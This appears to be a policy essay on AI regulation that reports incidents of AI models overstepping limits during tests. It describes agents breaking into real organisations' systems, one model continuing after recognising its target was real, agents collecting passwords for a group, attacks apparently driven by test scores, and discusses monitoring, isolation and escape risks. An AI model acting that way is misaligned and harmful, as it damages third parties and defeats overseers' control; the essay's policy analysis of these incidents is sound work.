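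OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online, and the models mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

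An earlier government review would not remove this danger, because examiners also have to run models with their safeguards off. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own tests in July, according to Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A law on safe testing would have to bind government testers and contractors as well as developers.

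**Incident reporting.** In July, OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, and Anthropic found all three within two days of starting. But the final White House framework contained no process for public incident reporting, Axios reported in September, and state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The House draft by Trahan and Obernolte would require incident reports, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

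The effect of such a duty depends on what triggers it. If OpenAI had been required to report only once it understood that its models had attacked somebody, officials would have heard nothing before 20 July. A duty to report any unauthorised internet access during a test would have applied in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. It would also produce many reports of harmless mishaps that somebody would have to read. Companies might also look less hard for incidents they would have to report. METR's investigators acknowledged that their report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern affected some of their decisions about what to write.

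METR also wants independent researchers to trace the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder reports that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

**Rules for internal use.** OpenAI had not applied its customer safeguards to the tests. It later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors with the incident in mind. Even so, a day's warning would have been enough to stop the test.

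A legislature could require that kind of monitoring, along with proper isolation and a named person who can halt a run. It could not sensibly require customer safeguards in every test, because they hide the abilities that testers need to measure. OpenAI says its new controls have brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and a smaller developer would find such controls harder to afford.

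**Disclosure of AI's role in research.** In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The group's August blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), published after the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had already recommended federal visibility into frontier development. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies also signed a call in July for the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress.

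If Calder were using an unreleased Heron to write the code for its successor, officials would learn of it from such a disclosure months before either model reached a customer. The disclosure would help less with a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which happened while the models were being tested. Calder would have to reveal something about its research methods, which are among its most valuable secrets, so the details would need to stay confidential.

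### Open-weight and foreign models

Epoch AI puts the overall lag behind the frontier at about four months. UK AISI's range of four to seven months on hacking tasks comes from tests of two Chinese models. thezvi relays a more recent test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model behind the frontier, compromised every Firefox release between 17 September and 26 October for about $1,000. Firefox's makers had announced fixes that users could not yet install. The model failed in similar tests against Chrome, but it never refused the task.

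To see what a thirty-day review achieves, suppose Calder is ready to sell Heron on day 0 and a free model of equal ability appears 120 days later.

| Case | Defenders get Heron | Criminals can buy access | Free equivalent appears | Defenders' head start over the free model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 120 | 120 days |
| Review; defenders wait too | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 120 | 90 days |
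| Review; defenders have access during it | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 120 | 120 days |
| The same, but the free model's developer copies Heron's answers | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 150 | 150 days |

If defenders have to wait too, the review uses up a quarter of their time. If they can use Heron during the review, they gain thirty days on criminals who would have bought access and tried to bypass the safeguards, but nothing on criminals who wait for the free model, unless its developer depends on distilling Heron and the review delays that too. Blaze Media (2026) makes roughly this argument, that Chinese progress would slow with American progress because so much Chinese progress comes from copying. A seven-month lag would add ninety days to each figure in the last column without changing the review's contribution.

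The head start also has to be long enough for the slowest operators. If Heron went on sale on 1 April, the free equivalent would arrive around the start of August, a month before the utility with the September shutdown could install its fixes. Funding utilities to patch or disconnect such equipment sooner might protect them better than a second month of review.

The White House framework reportedly exempts open models. This matters little for Chinese developers, who were unlikely to volunteer for review, but it could matter for an American developer about to publish the weights of a frontier model. While review is voluntary, the exemption does limited harm because Calder could refuse anyway. In a compulsory law, it would give Calder a reason to publish Heron, which is riskier than selling it. Brookings' Kyle Chan told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more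 than Chinese competition. A legislature could address that concern by exempting only open models no more capable than those already free to download. Officials may still narrow or drop the exemption. Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal that they told companies in August they were considering adding open-weight models.

Washington has other ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and in November officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper relaying Reuters. These measures may protect an agency from a model it can't trust, but they don't stop a criminal from downloading the same model and using it to attack that agency.

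A Commerce Department rule of 16 November restricts remote access to advanced American computing through data centres in third countries. It might lengthen the lag by slowing training in China, which would give American defenders more time to prepare. The rule was only weeks old in early December, and China's foreign ministry had already condemned it as economic coercion.

### Changes after release

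Reviewers examine a model in one setting. According to METR, the Hugging Face agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI found that the agents had also used an exceptional amount of reasoning effort. The NSA could test Heron one run at a time and clear it, and six months later a customer could run 500 copies for a week, all sharing notes. Calder would have no update to report because it would have changed nothing.

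Safeguards can also fail, as Fable 5's did within days of its launch. Instructions matter too, and Anthropic thinks its models might have behaved differently if it had told them they could reach the internet.

Examiners could allow for some of this by testing groups of agents and giving them a generous budget, but they would still have to guess at tools not yet built. In a May letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended reviewing developers rather than individual models, because capability now depends on the model, the computing power and the "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Duties on Calder would continue after Heron's release and would cover how it monitors customers and responds to new jailbreaks. Like any rule about companies, they would also cover a lot of harmless work.

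Monitoring is the most direct remedy for a paid service, but it largely burdens innocent users. In a made-up example, Heron handles a million sessions a day, and ten of them are attacks. A monitor that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand would flag nine attacks and about 1,000 harmless sessions. Calder's staff could not investigate them all at once. If the service paused each flagged session, it would interrupt some defenders. Hospitals and banks may also object to Calder reading what their staff type.

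### Dangers other than hacking

Reviews under the White House order test only for hacking. Supporters of covering more threats point out that a pathogen could kill far more people than a water shortage, and that nobody can withdraw it once it spreads. Anthropic's draft bill would let a court block a model over a sufficiently severe threat from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or an AI that escapes human control, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The American AI Security Act would add chemical and radiological weapons.

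The case for including loss of control became stronger in July. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". OpenAI also used the words "warning shot". Some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun gathering access and passwords for the group, but others refused to take part, and the attack as a whole seems to have been about test scores. Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well models act as their developers intend. Neither company's evidence shows a model seeking power for its own sake, but that distinction may matter little to an organisation whose systems have been broken into.

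Opponents of widening the review worry that it will keep expanding. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute already calls the existing framework a "de facto licensing regime", though it is voluntary and covers few companies. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists criteria for acting against the risks of automated AI research, including avoiding any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

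Arithmetic supports part of this worry. In the invented year, a hacking test cleared 80% of the 36 harmless models and sent 7.2 of them to review. Suppose officials add a biology test and a loss-of-control test, each as accurate as the first, and the tests make their mistakes independently. A harmless model then has a 51% chance (0.8^3) of passing all three, so 17.6 harmless models go to review. With five such tests, 24.2 go to review, about two-thirds of the harmless models. Officials could keep the number near seven by setting each of the three tests to clear 93% of harmless models, but each test would then miss more of the dangerous models.

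Examiners may be able to review for loss of control while avoiding most of that increase. An agent generally needs hacking skill to break out of a well-isolated system, so a hacking test would flag many of the models most able to escape. Examiners could then check how a flagged model behaves when it finds that a target is real, or when another agent urges it to exceed its instructions. This would lengthen some reviews without adding any models to the list. This approach would not catch a model that got out through an open connection, as Anthropic's did, and good isolation is the better protection against that.

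Biology needs a separate test, because a model's skill with pathogens doesn't depend on its skill with computers. This test is harder to run, because examiners can't let a volunteer finish a weapon to see whether the model helped, so they have to judge from partial tasks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's blueprint for federal law also includes biodefence in a broader national resilience strategy. Stronger biodefence would help against any pathogen, whether or not its maker had used a reviewed model, but it takes years to build.
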